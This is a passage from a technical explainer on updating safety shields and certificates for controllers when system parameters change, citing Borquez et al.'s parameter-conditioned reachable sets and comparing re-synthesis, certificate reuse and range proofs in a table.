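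The shield added at most 15 percent to the running time of training, because the difficult reasoning happens beforehand. An expert has to write the parametric model, find an invariant, and prove that the controller preserves it and always has a safe action. A theorem prover can do much of this automatically if the equations have polynomial solutions and the unknowns are plain numbers, but other cases may need manual guidance.

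**Parameters as extra states.** The method in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) needs less expert work but gives up the proof. It treats each parameter that might change as an additional state variable that stays constant over time, and solves the reachability problem once for the enlarged system. This gives a safe set for every value of the parameter, so when the parameter changes, the machine looks up the set for the new value. Borquez and colleagues consider warm starts too slow for real-time use and limited to systems with relatively few variables.

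A grid would be too large for the enlarged system, so they train a neural network to satisfy the reachability equation at randomly chosen states and parameter values. In one example, two vehicles must not collide, and the parameter is the turning limit of one of them. Training took 75 minutes on one graphics card, hardly longer than for a fixed limit. Their largest example has nine state variables and three parameters. They also simulated a rocket whose landing pad drifts and a robot that keeps clear of a walking person.

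In the two-vehicle simulation, an engine fault temporarily halved the fleeing vehicle's turning limit. The vehicle collided when it used the old safe set and narrowly escaped when it used the updated one. The fault had left it in a state that was unsafe under the new limit, and it escaped only because it immediately took the best evasive action and the fault ended in time. Even an instant update cannot restore a guarantee if the change puts the system outside the new safe set.

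Borquez and colleagues state that they provide no formal guarantees, because the network only approximates the true safe set. They also assume that the machine has access to the current value of each parameter.

Polynomial certificates could combine the lookup with a proof. In the one-dimensional system, the old certificate proves the program u = −(θ + 2)s safe for every θ, so after a change someone only has to enter the new value. For the pendulum, a designer could add the inverse of the mass as a third variable, which keeps the dynamics polynomial. A certificate of degree 4 would then have 35 coefficients instead of 15. For the 8-car platoon, one extra parameter would raise the number at the same degree from 4,845 to 5,985. Nobody seems to have timed either proof, but the pendulum's increase looks harmless, while the platoon's would slow down a proof that already took nine minutes.

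### Comparing the approaches

The approaches differ mainly in when the work happens and in how much someone has to foresee.

| | Re-synthesis | Reuse | Range proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before the change | The first shield | The first certificate | An expert's proof, or about an hour of training for a learned safe set |
| Delay after the change | 4 to 10 minutes in the tests of 2019 | Seconds or less for a change in one region, minutes to hours for reachable sets | One evaluation at each control step |
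| Caution | Little, if the new model is exact | Assumes the worst inside a changed region; usually none after a warm start | Assumes the worst value in the range until data narrow it |
| What someone must foresee | Nothing | Nothing | The form of the change and its largest size |
| What someone must know afterwards | The complete new environment | The affected region, or the complete new environment | The new parameter value, or nothing if the proof covers the whole range |

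The times come from different systems and computers, so only the large differences between them matter. A range proof is the only approach that can protect an unstable machine during the first seconds after a change, but only if the designer anticipated that change. For example, a proof for every mass between 1 and 2 kg does not cover a loose motor cable. Re-synthesis can handle any change the engineer can write down, as long as the machine can wait for the new shield.

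Reusing the old proof doesn't require predicting the change, but it depends on a certificate that wasn't built for reuse. Lutz and colleagues plan to train certificates so that more of the guarantee survives a change. A designer of programmatic shields could do something similar by choosing, from the certificates the solver can find, one whose value is as low as possible at the initial states. That would leave more room to shrink the invariant later.

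An engineer can also combine the approaches by using a program proved for the whole range, such as u = −6s in the one-dimensional system, as the backup while re-synthesizing to find one that pushes less hard. Both programs can use the certificate E(s) = s² − 1, so the state is already inside the new program's invariant when the engineer swaps them, and the machine does not have to stop.
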